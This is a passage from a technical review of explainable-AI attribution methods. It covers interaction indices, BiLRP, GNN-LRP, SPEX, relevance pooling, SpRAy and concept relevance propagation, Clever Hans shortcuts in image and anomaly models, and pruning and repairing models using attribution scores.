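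The definition extends to larger groups, and then there is more than one reasonable way to share out the total. Consider f = x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero:

| Explanation | Each feature | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1/3 | – | – |
| SHAP interaction values | −1/6 | 1/2 | – |
| Shapley–Taylor index, pairs | 0 | 1/3 | – |
| Every group scored separately | 0 | 0 | 1 |

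Every row adds up to 1 once all three features and all three pairs are counted. But adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the main effects of −1/6 are an artefact of describing a three-way interaction using only single features and pairs. Only the last row describes the model correctly, and it needs a score for every possible group. The *shapiq* software can calculate 18 such indices and related quantities exactly, which suggests that the axioms leave the choice of index largely open.

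### Age and sex in a mortality model

The best-known application is in *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), which used a US health survey that examined people between 1971 and 1974 and checked in 1992 who had died. After filtering, the data covered 14,407 people with 79 features each, and 4,785 of them had a recorded death. The researchers trained gradient-boosted trees to predict the risk of death and calculated the interaction values for each person.

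The ordinary SHAP scores for sex showed that being male always raised the predicted risk, but they did not clearly show how the gap between men and women depended on age. A plot of the interaction between age and sex showed that the gap changed over the lifetime and was largest at age 60. The researchers suggest that cardiovascular deaths among men around that age could explain the peak. That is plausible, but the plot describes the model's predictions and can't confirm a cause.

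Blood pressure gave a similar result. People in the survey with the same systolic reading of 180 had quite different SHAP scores for it. Much of this spread came from an interaction with age, because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more when it appeared early in life. With only one score per feature, a doctor would see that the reading mattered more for one patient than for another, but not why.

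### Second-order terms and the similarity of two inputs

Taylor expansion provides another route, because each of its second-order terms belongs to a pair of features. For two different features i and j, the term is

[∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ at x̃] × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × (xⱼ − x̃ⱼ).

For the model 2x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), a first-order Taylor expansion around the origin explains none of the output. The mixed second derivative is 2, so the second-order term assigns the full output of 2 to the pair of features.

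This doesn't work directly for a ReLU network, because the network is piecewise linear and its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. This problem goes away when a model compares two inputs. A typical similarity model passes both inputs, x and x′, through the same network, which turns each into a list of h numbers. The model then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Even if the network is linear near each input, these products contain terms that pair a feature of x with a feature of x′.

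Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, used this structure for a method called BiLRP. It runs LRP backwards from each of the h numbers, once for each input, and multiplies the results:

Rᵢᵢ′ = Σₘ Rᵢₘ × Rᵢ′ₘ,

where Rᵢₘ is the relevance of feature i of x for the m-th number, and Rᵢ′ₘ is the same for feature i′ of x′.

For example, the small network with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) turns (2, 1) into (1, 3) and (3, 1) into (2, 4), so the similarity between the two inputs is 1 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 14. LRP-0 gives scores of (2, −1) for h₁ and (2, 1) for h₂ on the first input, and (3, −1) and (3, 1) on the second. The pair of first features gets 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12, and the pair of second features gets (−1) × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 2. The two mixed pairs get zero, so the total is 14.

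BiLRP saves much computation by multiplying finished LRP scores instead of storing a score for every pair of neurons in the hidden layers. It still needs 2h backward passes, so Eberle and colleagues first compressed the output of the image network VGG-16 to 100 numbers. They derived BiLRP's rules from deep Taylor decomposition, again treating a factor as constant, so the objections of Sixt and Landgraf apply here too.

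Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP against a known answer by writing a program that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits and training a network to reproduce it almost perfectly. BiLRP recovered the matching digits better than three simpler methods. The test assumes that two models with the same outputs should have the same explanation. LRP can explain such models differently, as it did for the two networks that compute the larger of two inputs, so the result is reassuring but may not hold for other networks.

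Photographs of faces gave a more convincing result, because a few explanations led to a prediction that a separate experiment could have refuted. BiLRP showed that when the similarity model used layer 31 of VGG-16, the last layer of features before the classifier, it matched little more than the eyes or the nose. With layer 17, it matched much more of the face. The researchers suspected that layer 31 had specialised too much in its original task, and tested this by training SVMs to identify 605 people from each layer's activations. Accuracy was 62% with layer 17 and 19% with layer 31.

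BiLRP also revealed a Clever Hans effect. In a video of a football player taking a corner kick, the model rated neighbouring frames as similar partly because of the corner flag, which stood still behind the moving player. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) later adapted the method to sentences, where the scores connect words in one text with words in the other.

### Walks through a graph

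Graph neural networks work on data made of nodes and connections, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In each layer, every node collects information from its neighbours and usually from itself. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which assigns relevance to walks instead of individual nodes. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one per layer, along which information can reach the output. GNN-LRP scores a walk by propagating relevance backwards as usual but keeping, at each layer, only the part that passes through the walk's node.

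Suppose two connected nodes, A and B, start with the values 2 and 1. In each of two layers, each node replaces its value with the sum of the two. The values become 3 and 3, then 6 and 6, and the model outputs their total, 12. Of the eight walks, the four that start at A have a relevance of 2 each, and the four that start at B have a relevance of 1 each. Ordinary LRP would give only the sums, 8 for A and 4 for B.

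Six of the eight walks use the connection between A and B, and their relevance adds up to 9. Without that connection, the nodes would keep their values and the output would be 3, which is 9 less. Walks therefore show how connections act together. The Shapley interaction index measures something different, and it is zero for the two starting values because this model adds up its inputs.

The drawback is that the number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. According to *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026), a graph with M nodes and a network with L layers have M^(L+1) possible walks, or 160,000 for 20 nodes and three layers. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method that finds the most relevant walks in polynomial time, without listing them all, by passing the best partial walks from layer to layer.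 The search is exact for walks through individual neurons and approximate for walks through whole nodes.

### What interactions cost

The mortality model's 79 features form 3,081 pairs and 79,079 groups of three. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Lundberg and colleagues estimated the processor time needed for another of their datasets, which has 333 features from 10,745 visits by kidney patients. Sampling would have taken almost two days for ordinary Shapley values and more than three years for interaction values. Their exact algorithm made the calculation feasible, but it works only for trees.

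Estimates also become less precise as groups grow. A pairwise interaction combines four model outputs with alternating signs, and a five-way interaction combines 32, so errors accumulate while the interaction itself is often small. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) analysed a common sampling estimator in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. With n features and m sampled coalitions, its variance for interactions among k ≥ 2 features grows in proportion to n^(k−1)/m. With 100 features, moving from pairs to groups of three can therefore require 100 times as many model runs for the same precision.

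According to *Explainable artificial intelligence for personalized prognosis in pancreatic cancer*, retraining the same type of model with the same settings can also change the order of feature pairs with similar importance.

The simplest remedy is to use fewer features. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) studied prompts with five components, so running all 32 combinations gave exact interactions. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) studied models that answer questions about videos, and treated each whole frame and each word as one feature. They scored features only individually, but the same grouping would also reduce the number of pairs. However, grouping hides any interactions inside a group.

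### Searching for the few that matter

Long texts have too many words to calculate every interaction, but most interactions seem to be close to zero. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) makes use of this. In its example sentence, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that give each word a single score rate both "never" and "fails" as positive. Those scores are hard to understand without seeing that the two words form a double negative.

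SPEX masks different sets of words, records the model's outputs and fits a sum of terms to them. Each term belongs to a group of words, adding a fixed amount if an even number of those words are present and subtracting it if the number is odd. SPEX chooses the masks so that the terms fall into buckets and each measurement gives a bucket's total. Because few terms are large, many buckets contain only one that matters. Further masks flip that term's sign in a pattern that depends on the words in its group. SPEX identifies the group from this pattern, in the same way that an error-correcting code recovers a garbled message.

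Earlier interaction methods could handle about 20 features, and SPEX can handle about 1,000. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's response to random masks up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions. With 100 features, there are about 79 million possible groups of up to five, and SPEX needs roughly 20,000 model runs to find the groups whose features interact. Running a large language model that many times still takes a lot of computation.

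In one case study, Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". It was as if the model were matching the prompt to the famous version of the puzzle. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, while replacing all four words with synonyms cut the failure rate to nearly zero. This supports SPEX's explanation, but it doesn't show whether replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would have been enough.

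*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model runs about tenfold. It uses the observation that when a large group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. In 20 samples each from a film review task and an image captioning task, this held for more than 80% of the subgroups checked. Gradient-boosted trees learn such patterns well because they add one feature at a time, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's response to masking and extracts the interactions from the trees. On inputs of about 60 to 500 features, it predicted the response roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear model.

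The shortcut fails when features matter only as a group. If a model responds only when exactly one of two words is present, neither word is informative on its own, so splitting on either one first does not improve a tree's fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse on functions without the hierarchy. Users can check for this failure by testing the trees on masks not used in training, and an interaction score from this kind of method should come with the result.

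Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP, from May 2026, also imitates the model with trees, but calculates the trees' interactions much faster. It can then estimate what the trees missed and correct for it. Across 54 datasets, its errors were lower, often by several orders of magnitude, than those of ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, which extends KernelSHAP to interactions. Many of the models for tabular data were boosted trees, which gives a tree-based imitation an advantage, but ProxySHAP also had lower errors than the other two methods on neural networks.

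The correction helped most for pairs and for models with fewer than 30 features. In larger cases it could make the estimates worse, as the variance formula suggests. When Thies and colleagues explained how CLIP compared 200 image–caption pairs, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result.

Faster searches don't make the results easier to read. ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to preserve the accuracy of its trees, and many of those terms involve overlapping groups of words. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing interactions by hand is slow. *Beyond TreeSHAP*, which extended exact tree explanations to groups of any size, called in 2024 for user studies on whether higher-order explanations help people understand a model better. Participants in Labarta and colleagues' experiment struggled even with a single heatmap, so a list of 200 interactions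 seems unlikely to help unless somebody first picks out the few relevant to the reader's question.

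## How do scores for single inputs become statements about a model's strategy?

Interaction scores, like ordinary attributions, mostly explain one prediction at a time, but someone deciding whether to trust a model wants to know what it does in general. The claim that a model relies on a copyright tag, for example, covers thousands of predictions, too many for anyone to study each heatmap carefully.

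### Adding up the scores

If an attribution method conserves the output, people can add up its scores over many cases as well as within one. Samek and colleagues call this relevance pooling. For a group of features I and a group of cases G, the pooled score is

R(I, G) = Σₙ Σᵢ Rᵢₙ,

where Rᵢₙ is the score of feature i in case n, and the sums run over the cases in G and the features in I. However one draws the groups, the pooled scores still add up to the total of the outputs being explained.

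Samek and colleagues pooled the scores of the network that predicts concrete strength. They sorted the samples into three clusters with k-means and separated age from the features that describe the mixture. Most of the features that set a cluster apart, especially age, had negative pooled scores. The researchers concluded that the model associates a typical age and mixture with strong concrete, and unusually high or low values with weak concrete. The exception was one cluster whose mixture contributed positively to the predicted strength.

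Pooling can also hide effects. If cement adds 5 points to one sample's prediction and takes 5 points from another's, its pooled score is zero, although it mattered a lot both times. Adding up absolute values avoids this, but the totals no longer match the outputs.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used pooling to follow how networks learn the game Breakout. They trained six networks for 200 epochs, each consisting of 100,000 updates of the weights, and saved a copy after every epoch. They then ran all the copies on the same frames, recorded from a game by a fully trained network. This meant that they could test even a beginner on a tunnel that it would never have dug itself. For the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, they calculated

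r = (object's share of the relevance) / (object's share of the frame's area).

A ball that covers 1% of the frame and receives 10% of the relevance has a score of 10. The ball's score rose first, and the paddle's followed a few epochs later. The tunnel's score kept rising until about epoch 80 and then stayed almost constant.

These heatmaps came mostly from the z⁺ rule, which may respond too little to a network's later layers, where one would expect to find its strategy. But the networks' play supports the interpretation, because they began trying to dig tunnels after about 40 epochs. Pooling the scores also helped in comparing network designs. A network with one fully connected layer instead of two focused on the ball and paddle very early, but the tunnel never became important to it. It returned only about three out of four balls and played worse than people do.

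In another game, Video Pinball, a network scored above human level, but its heatmaps never highlighted the flippers. The network steered the ball by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the game's penalty for tilting. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that someone watching only the play would need to see many more games to notice this.

### Sorting heatmaps into clusters

Pooling requires somebody to choose the groups in advance. Nobody would have measured the relevance in the corner of the horse photographs before knowing about the copyright tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), in which an algorithm looks for groups of similar heatmaps:

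1. Compute an LRP heatmap for each image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Connect similar heatmaps to form a graph, and calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the connections.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, which suggests how many well-separated clusters there are.
5. Show the clusters to a person.

Suppose heatmaps A and B resemble each other, as do C and D, but the two pairs have nothing in common. In the simplest version, the matrix has each heatmap's number of connections on the diagonal and −1 for each connected pair. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second one indicates two clusters. If B and C are also slightly similar, with a connection of strength 0.1, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The jump still comes after the second one.

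SpRAy found four clusters among the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" images. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider. In another, it was on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the remaining two, it was on the copyright tag, with upright photographs in one cluster and wide ones in the other. SpRAy compares where the relevance lies, so it can split the same strategy into two clusters if the evidence is in different places.

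SpRAy also found a flaw in the neural network that had seemed sound on horses. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. When they then changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly.

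Samek and colleagues describe a similar result for VGG-16 on ImageNet. A few heatmaps for "garbage truck" differed from the rest because their relevance was on a watermark in the bottom left corner. The watermark appeared only in the training images, so relying on it lowered the network's test accuracy instead of inflating it.

### Do analysts find only what they can recognise?

The algorithm forms the clusters, but a person decides what they mean. A cluster of heatmaps that all highlight a watermark is easy to name and makes a good example in a paper. People may dismiss a cluster of faint smudges as noise, even if it reflects something the model relies on. We therefore can't learn from the published examples how many strategies analysts overlooked, or how much of a model's behaviour the named clusters cover.

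This objection is weaker when somebody tests the interpretation. The researchers had not set out to find the aeroplane padding, and changing it changed the model's output. If every named cluster has to pass such a test, the analysts' preferences will mostly cause them to miss flaws, not to report false ones. SpRAy is therefore useful for finding some flaws, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model has none. It is probably best at finding flaws that stay in one place, because the heatmaps for a cue that moves around the image may not form a cluster.

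### From places to concepts

A pooled or clustered heatmap still shows only where the evidence lies. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses the relevance of hidden units to look for what the network detects there. In an image network, these units are usually channels, each applying one learned filter across the whole image.

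Concept relevance propagation (CRP) runs LRP backwards as usual until it reaches a chosen layer. There it keeps the relevance of the selected channels, sets the rest to zero and continues down to the pixels. The message from unit j to unit i below it becomes

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × δⱼ × Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of i to j, zⱼ is the sum of these contributions, and δⱼ is 1 if j is selected and 0 otherwise.

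In the small network used earlier to compare the propagation rules, x₂ scored zero under LRP-0 because its effects through the two hidden units cancelled. CRP separates these effects, giving x₂ a score of −1 when restricted to h₁ and 1 when restricted to h₂.

To find out what a channel detects, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which it received the most relevance. They do this instead of the older practice of collecting the images that activate it most, because a channel can be very active without affecting the prediction. They then cut the images down to the parts that mattered, so that a person can look for what these parts have in common.

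For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mostly highlighted the head. CRP separated the head's relevance into channels that the researchers called "red spot" and "black eyes". It also found channels for the dotted plumage on the body, which was the most relevant feature. The researchers say they based the names on their "subjective understanding" of the example images. A statement such as "the model uses black eyes" therefore depends on their interpretation, although the relevance scores don't.

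Software can suggest names too. In the comparison of two collections of face photographs, for example, the researchers used CLIP to find words that matched a direction in its feature space. Someone still has to check that the words fit, and a channel may have more than one meaning. Achtibat and colleagues found a channel in VGG-16 that responded to white lettering in watermarks. It helped the network recognise safes, whistles, mops and can openers, whose photographs often had such watermarks. But the network also used it for a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs, where thin white lines are good evidence.

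Channels that look alike can also have opposite effects. Four channels all responded to buttons, but a shared name such as "buttons" would have hidden how their effects differed. When the network classified a remote control, the two channels for round buttons counted in favour and a channel for keyboard keys counted against. For a laptop, these effects were almost exactly reversed.

### What the user study found

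Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether CRP helps non-experts. They trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border as evidence. Participants saw explanations of predictions for images with the border and had to decide whether the border had affected each prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
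| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so integrated gradients hardly helped. Yet the people who saw them were the most confident, at about 77%, just ahead of the CRP group at about 76%. Participants rated CRP the least clear of the study's five methods, which included SHAP and LRP.

This is better evidence than a few attractive examples, but the task was easier than discovering an unknown flaw because the participants knew which artefact to look for. The researchers acknowledge that knowing this may have affected the results. Even so, participants who saw CRP explanations wrongly blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect.

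### Inputs that people can read

The form of the input also affects whether people can infer a strategy from scores. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) collected 30,000 recordings of 60 people saying the digits from zero to nine. They used the recordings of the 12 women and 12 of the men to train two networks to recognise a speaker's sex. One network received the raw waveform, a list of 8,000 numbers, and was 91.74% accurate. The other received a spectrogram, a picture of each frequency's strength over time, and was 95.87% accurate.

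On the waveform, the relevance fell mainly on the largest values, which doesn't help much in understanding how men's and women's voices differ. The scores were not wrong, though; an explanation can be faithful to the model and still give a person almost no insight. In a similar network that recognised digits, setting the 1% of values with the highest relevance in each recording to zero lowered accuracy from 92.53% to 77%. Zeroing the largest 1% instead lowered it to 85%, and zeroing a random 1% hardly changed it.

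On the spectrogram, the relevance was concentrated at low frequencies, which suggested that the network used the fundamental frequency, which people hear as the pitch of a voice, and the harmonics just above it. To test this, Becker and colleagues stretched or compressed the frequencies so that the men's recordings roughly matched the women's pitch and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, so the network chose the opposite sex about 80% of the time. Spectrograms were less helpful for explaining digit recognition. The relevant regions differed between digits, but the researchers struggled to connect them with speech sounds.

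The spectrogram results explain a different network from the one that used waveforms. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) avoids this problem by adding a step that converts the waveform to frequencies and back. This leaves the original network's output unchanged but lets LRP score the frequencies. Suppose a model adds up the two values of the signal (3, 1). Its scores over time are 3 and 1. The signal can also be written as a steady part, (2, 2), plus an alternating part, (1, −1). The model returns 4 for the steady part and 0 for the alternating part, and these new scores show that it ignores the alternation. The 2023 study used this technique to compare the frequencies used by a waveform network with those used by a network trained on frequencies, averaging the scores over 3,000 recordings.

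### Anomaly detectors that are right for the wrong reason

Frequencies also turned out to matter for models that learn without labels. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, examined three detectors trained on normal images:

- A kernel density estimator flags images that are far from the training images.
- An autoencoder compresses each image and reconstructs it, and flags those it reconstructs badly.
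- A deep one-class model measures how unusual an image is using the features of a neural network.

They tested the detectors on distorted handwritten digits and on MVTec, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials in which people have marked the defects. For each kind, they calculated

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy.

Detection accuracy measures how well the detector ranks defective items above normal ones. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the marked defect. The Clever Hans score is detection accuracy minus explanation accuracy. For faulty toothbrushes, the deep model's detection accuracy was 96.4 out of 100 and its Clever Hans score was 76.0, so its explanation accuracy was only about 20.

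This score probably exaggerates the problem. Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels and a detector relies only on 25 of them, all equally. The cosine similarity is 25 / (√25 × √100) = 0.5, so a perfect detector would get a Clever Hans score of 50 even though all its evidence is on the defect. A poor heatmap would also raise the score, regardless of which pixels the detector uses.

The individual examples are more convincing. The density estimator responded more to the grain of a piece of wood than to the holes in it. The autoencoder gave a high anomaly score to a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, but the relevance was on fine details near the edge. The deep model responded to the boundary between a zip's fabric and the background instead of the place where the zip had come open.

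Kauffmann and colleagues trace these errors mainly to the detectors' structure. When images have many pixels, the distances between them become very similar, so the density estimator measures little more than the distance to the average image. The autoencoder can reconstruct some defects more easily than harmless details. The deep model's features discard some of the ways an image can be unusual. Averaging the three standardised anomaly scores reduced the Clever Hans score, although the deep model alone still detected anomalies better. The researchers expected the average to generalise better but did not test it under new conditions.

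### What happens when conditions change

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann et al., 2024) reports such tests on general-purpose models that turn images into lists of features, which developers then use to build classifiers. It also examines two anomaly detectors. D2Neighbors measures the distance to the nearest normal images, and PatchCore compares small regions using a neural network's features.

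| Model and task | Changed condition | Before | After | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | Only the more varied data source | 88.6% | 75.2% | – |
| CLIP, trucks | Logo added to every image | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR, fish | Only images with people | 82.2% | 78.6% | – |
| Barlow Twins, fish | Only images with people | 83.1% | 75.6% | – |
| D2Neighbors, defects | Smoother image resizing | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
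| PatchCore, defects | Smoother image resizing | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The percentages are accuracies, and the defect results are F1 scores. Missed defects and false alarms both lower an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. Researchers combined 2,597 older X-rays without COVID-19, all from one hospital, with 535 images from a varied online collection. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's features made no mistakes on the hospital's images. In the online collection, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 test images without it (40%), though this sample is small. The researchers used BiLRP, which scores pairs of features in two inputs, to find out why PubMedCLIP treated scans of COVID-19 patients as similar. The similarity was based mostly on text added to the scans.

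For the trucks, CLIP relied on a logo in the corner of some garbage truck photographs. When the researchers added such a logo to every image, 55.1% of the errors made with CLIP involved misclassifying other kinds of truck as garbage trucks. With the other models, the figure was below 15%.

In the fish images, the models responded to the people holding the fish. On images with people, more than 70% of the errors by SimCLR and Barlow Twins were misclassifications into the six kinds of fish that people most often hold in the photographs. The accuracies are less clear evidence. Barlow Twins did much better on images without people, at 81.1%, but SimCLR did about as badly on them as on images with people, at 78.4%, so the people can't fully explain its drop.

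Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects more to the training methods than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, which is easier when there is a person in the middle. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text and faces are useful clues for this. The logo hardly affected the classifiers built on SimCLR and Barlow Twins, even though they used the same truck photographs as the one built on CLIP. The data still mattered, because CLIP's classifier could link logos to garbage trucks only if the photographs of those trucks contained logos. CLIP's preference for text and faces could also bias the names it suggests for hidden units.

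*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, lists similar shortcuts in language models, cybersecurity and finance, among other areas. It treats them as a general result of how people train, evaluate and deploy AI systems.

The defect detectors failed for a different reason, which was not clear from pixel heatmaps alone. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, with some relevance scattered over the background. The researchers added a virtual layer for frequencies and found that much of the background relevance came from very fine detail, such as grain and noise. They then replaced the crude method for shrinking the photographs with one that smooths them, which improved the pictures but raised the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed from 4% to 26%. Without the fine detail, all the anomaly scores fell, and many defects no longer reached the threshold.

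Kauffmann and colleagues changed the underlying models instead of the classifiers built on them, so that every later use would benefit. In CLIP, they removed the channels in an early layer that responded most to text. Removing five almost eliminated the effect of the logo, while removing 20 lowered accuracy to 81.2% with or without the logo. For the defect detectors, they blurred all images before training and use, which restored the F1 scores and raised PatchCore's above its original level. Blurring is an obvious remedy when the new condition is a kind of smoothing. They did not test whether it helps with other changes, such as different lighting or a new camera.

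## What can attributions be used for besides being shown to people?

A program can use attribution scores to delete the lowest-scoring parts of a network or to change a model's computation while it runs. These uses are easier to test than explanations for people, because one can measure whether the altered model works better. But a ranking can be useful without correctly describing how the model works, and attribution is worth using only if its ranking beats simpler ones, such as those based on the size of the weights or the raw gradient.

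### Removing the least relevant parts

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing weights, neurons or larger units. In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) used LRP to choose which filters to remove from image networks. They added up each filter's relevance over a set of reference images, removed the filters with the lowest totals, and repeated. When they retrained the network during pruning, LRP did as well as other criteria or better. Its advantage was clearest with little data and no retraining, probably because retraining lets the remaining filters take over the functions of the removed ones.

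Two sets of attribution scores can both be correct but differ in how useful they are for a task. Suppose a model computes max(h₁, h₂) + h₃, with h₁ = h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 0.1, so its output is 1.1. Occlusion gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.1, and Shapley values with a zero baseline are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Occlusion is better for choosing one unit to remove, because it selects h₁ or h₂ and the output stays at 1.1. Shapley values are better for choosing two units to remove at once. They select h₃ and one of the duplicates, which leaves an output of 1, while occlusion selects both duplicates and leaves 0.1. If the scores were recomputed after the first removal, both methods would leave an output of 1 after the second.

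Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues extended LRP pruning to language models in 2025. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested how reliable such importance rankings are in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Mishra computed the scores with a form of occlusion instead of LRP, replacing the output of one attention head (one of the units that perform attention in parallel) with its average and measuring how much less likely a chosen part of the model's own correct text became.

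The final answer is a poor part of the output to score, because by then the model has usually stated the answer in its reasoning and only has to copy it. Almost no heads matter for copying. In one small model, a single head received 97% of the total importance, so the ranking put that head first and the others in nearly arbitrary order. Mishra compared this ranking with one based on the reasoning text, using grade-school maths problems and removing enough heads from each model to halve its accuracy under the better ranking.

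| Model | Heads removed | Extra accuracy lost by scoring the answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 40 of 336 | 27.6 points | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 44 of 336 | 32.2 points | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | 118 of 784 | −1.1 points | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 118 of 784 | 20.5 points | −7.4 to 38.4 |

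The result is clear for the two small models but unresolved for the larger ones, which had only three repetitions each instead of five. Mishra also found that the two closest earlier methods do not score the final answer this way. One of them, *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), protects the components with the highest causal scores.

Attribution beat the simplest alternative here. Removing heads according to the size of their weights reduced the small DeepSeek model's accuracy from about 63% to 1.2%. But even with attribution, removing 12% to 15% of the heads halved accuracy, so the method did not produce a usable smaller model. The usual measure of damage could also be misleading. In the larger Qwen model, the ranking that appeared to lower accuracy by 20.5 points left the model slightly better at predicting the reasoning text.

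Single neurons were too small to score reliably. When Mishra ranked them on two halves of the data, the rank correlation was 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons. For each of 50 such groups, the sum of the individual scores predicted that removing the group would help, but removing it hurt in 45 cases. Interactions between neurons could explain this, but measurement error may also have contributed, because the individual effects were below the noise floor.

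Mishra also tried to isolate neurons that matter only for reasoning by subtracting their importance for other text. Removing the top 1% of neurons by this measure raised the loss on reasoning text by 0.42, while removing the top 1% by importance without the subtraction raised it by 0.70. Removing random groups raised it by less than 0.09, so both rankings were informative, but the subtraction made the ranking less useful.

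### Repairing a model

Once a person has recognised an artefact in the explanations, a program can try to stop the model from using it. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, described two ways to do this. One adds the artefact to training examples of every class and retrains the model, so that the artefact no longer helps to tell the classes apart. The other needs no retraining. It finds a direction v in a hidden layer that represents the artefact, and resets each image's activations a along that direction:

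a′ = a − [v · (a − z)] v,

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of images without the artefact.

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), z = (1, 0.5) and a = (3, 2). The image's activation a exceeds the clean average z by 2.4 along v, so the new activation is (3 − 1.44, 2 − 1.92) = (1.56, 0.08), which matches the clean average along v.

But this also removes anything else the model represents along v. The VGG-16 channel that responded to white lettering also helped to recognise a puma's whiskers, so deleting it would remove useful evidence along with the misleading evidence. Kauffmann and colleagues found this trade-off in CLIP. Removing a few text channels almost ended its reliance on the logo, but removing more reduced accuracy.

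A successful repair can lower test accuracy. If the test photographs of horses also contain the copyright tag, a model that stops using the tag loses a clue that works on those photographs. A fair test needs images without the tag, or images of other classes with the tag added.

Another approach adds a training penalty that grows with the relevance assigned to the artefact. This can teach the model to produce a clean explanation without changing its behaviour much. In Frye and colleagues' income model, for example, fine-tuning reduced the average interventional score for sex to zero but left almost all predictions unchanged. Checking whether such a repair worked therefore requires something other than the attribution used in training.

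Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues reviewed such methods in *Beyond Explaining* (2022) and concluded that explanations can help to improve models, but that success depends on the model, the dataset and the explanation method. More recent work applies the idea to language models. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the AttnLRP rules to give each parameter a relevance score, which guides fine-tuning. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues used LRP to find and remove the parts of a model responsible for unwanted behaviour such as toxic output.

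### Replacing the gradient with relevance

Researchers often use activation patching to find the parts of a language model that carry out a task. They start with two prompts that differ in one respect. The first might be "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The second swaps the two names. The researchers run the model on the first prompt, but replace one component's activation n with n′, its value on the second prompt. They record the change in L, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

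This is a direct intervention, but it requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, using the gradient:

effect ≈ (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept this formula but replaced the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP. A component's relevance is its activation times ρ, so relevance patching computes

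effect ≈ (n′ − n) · ρ.

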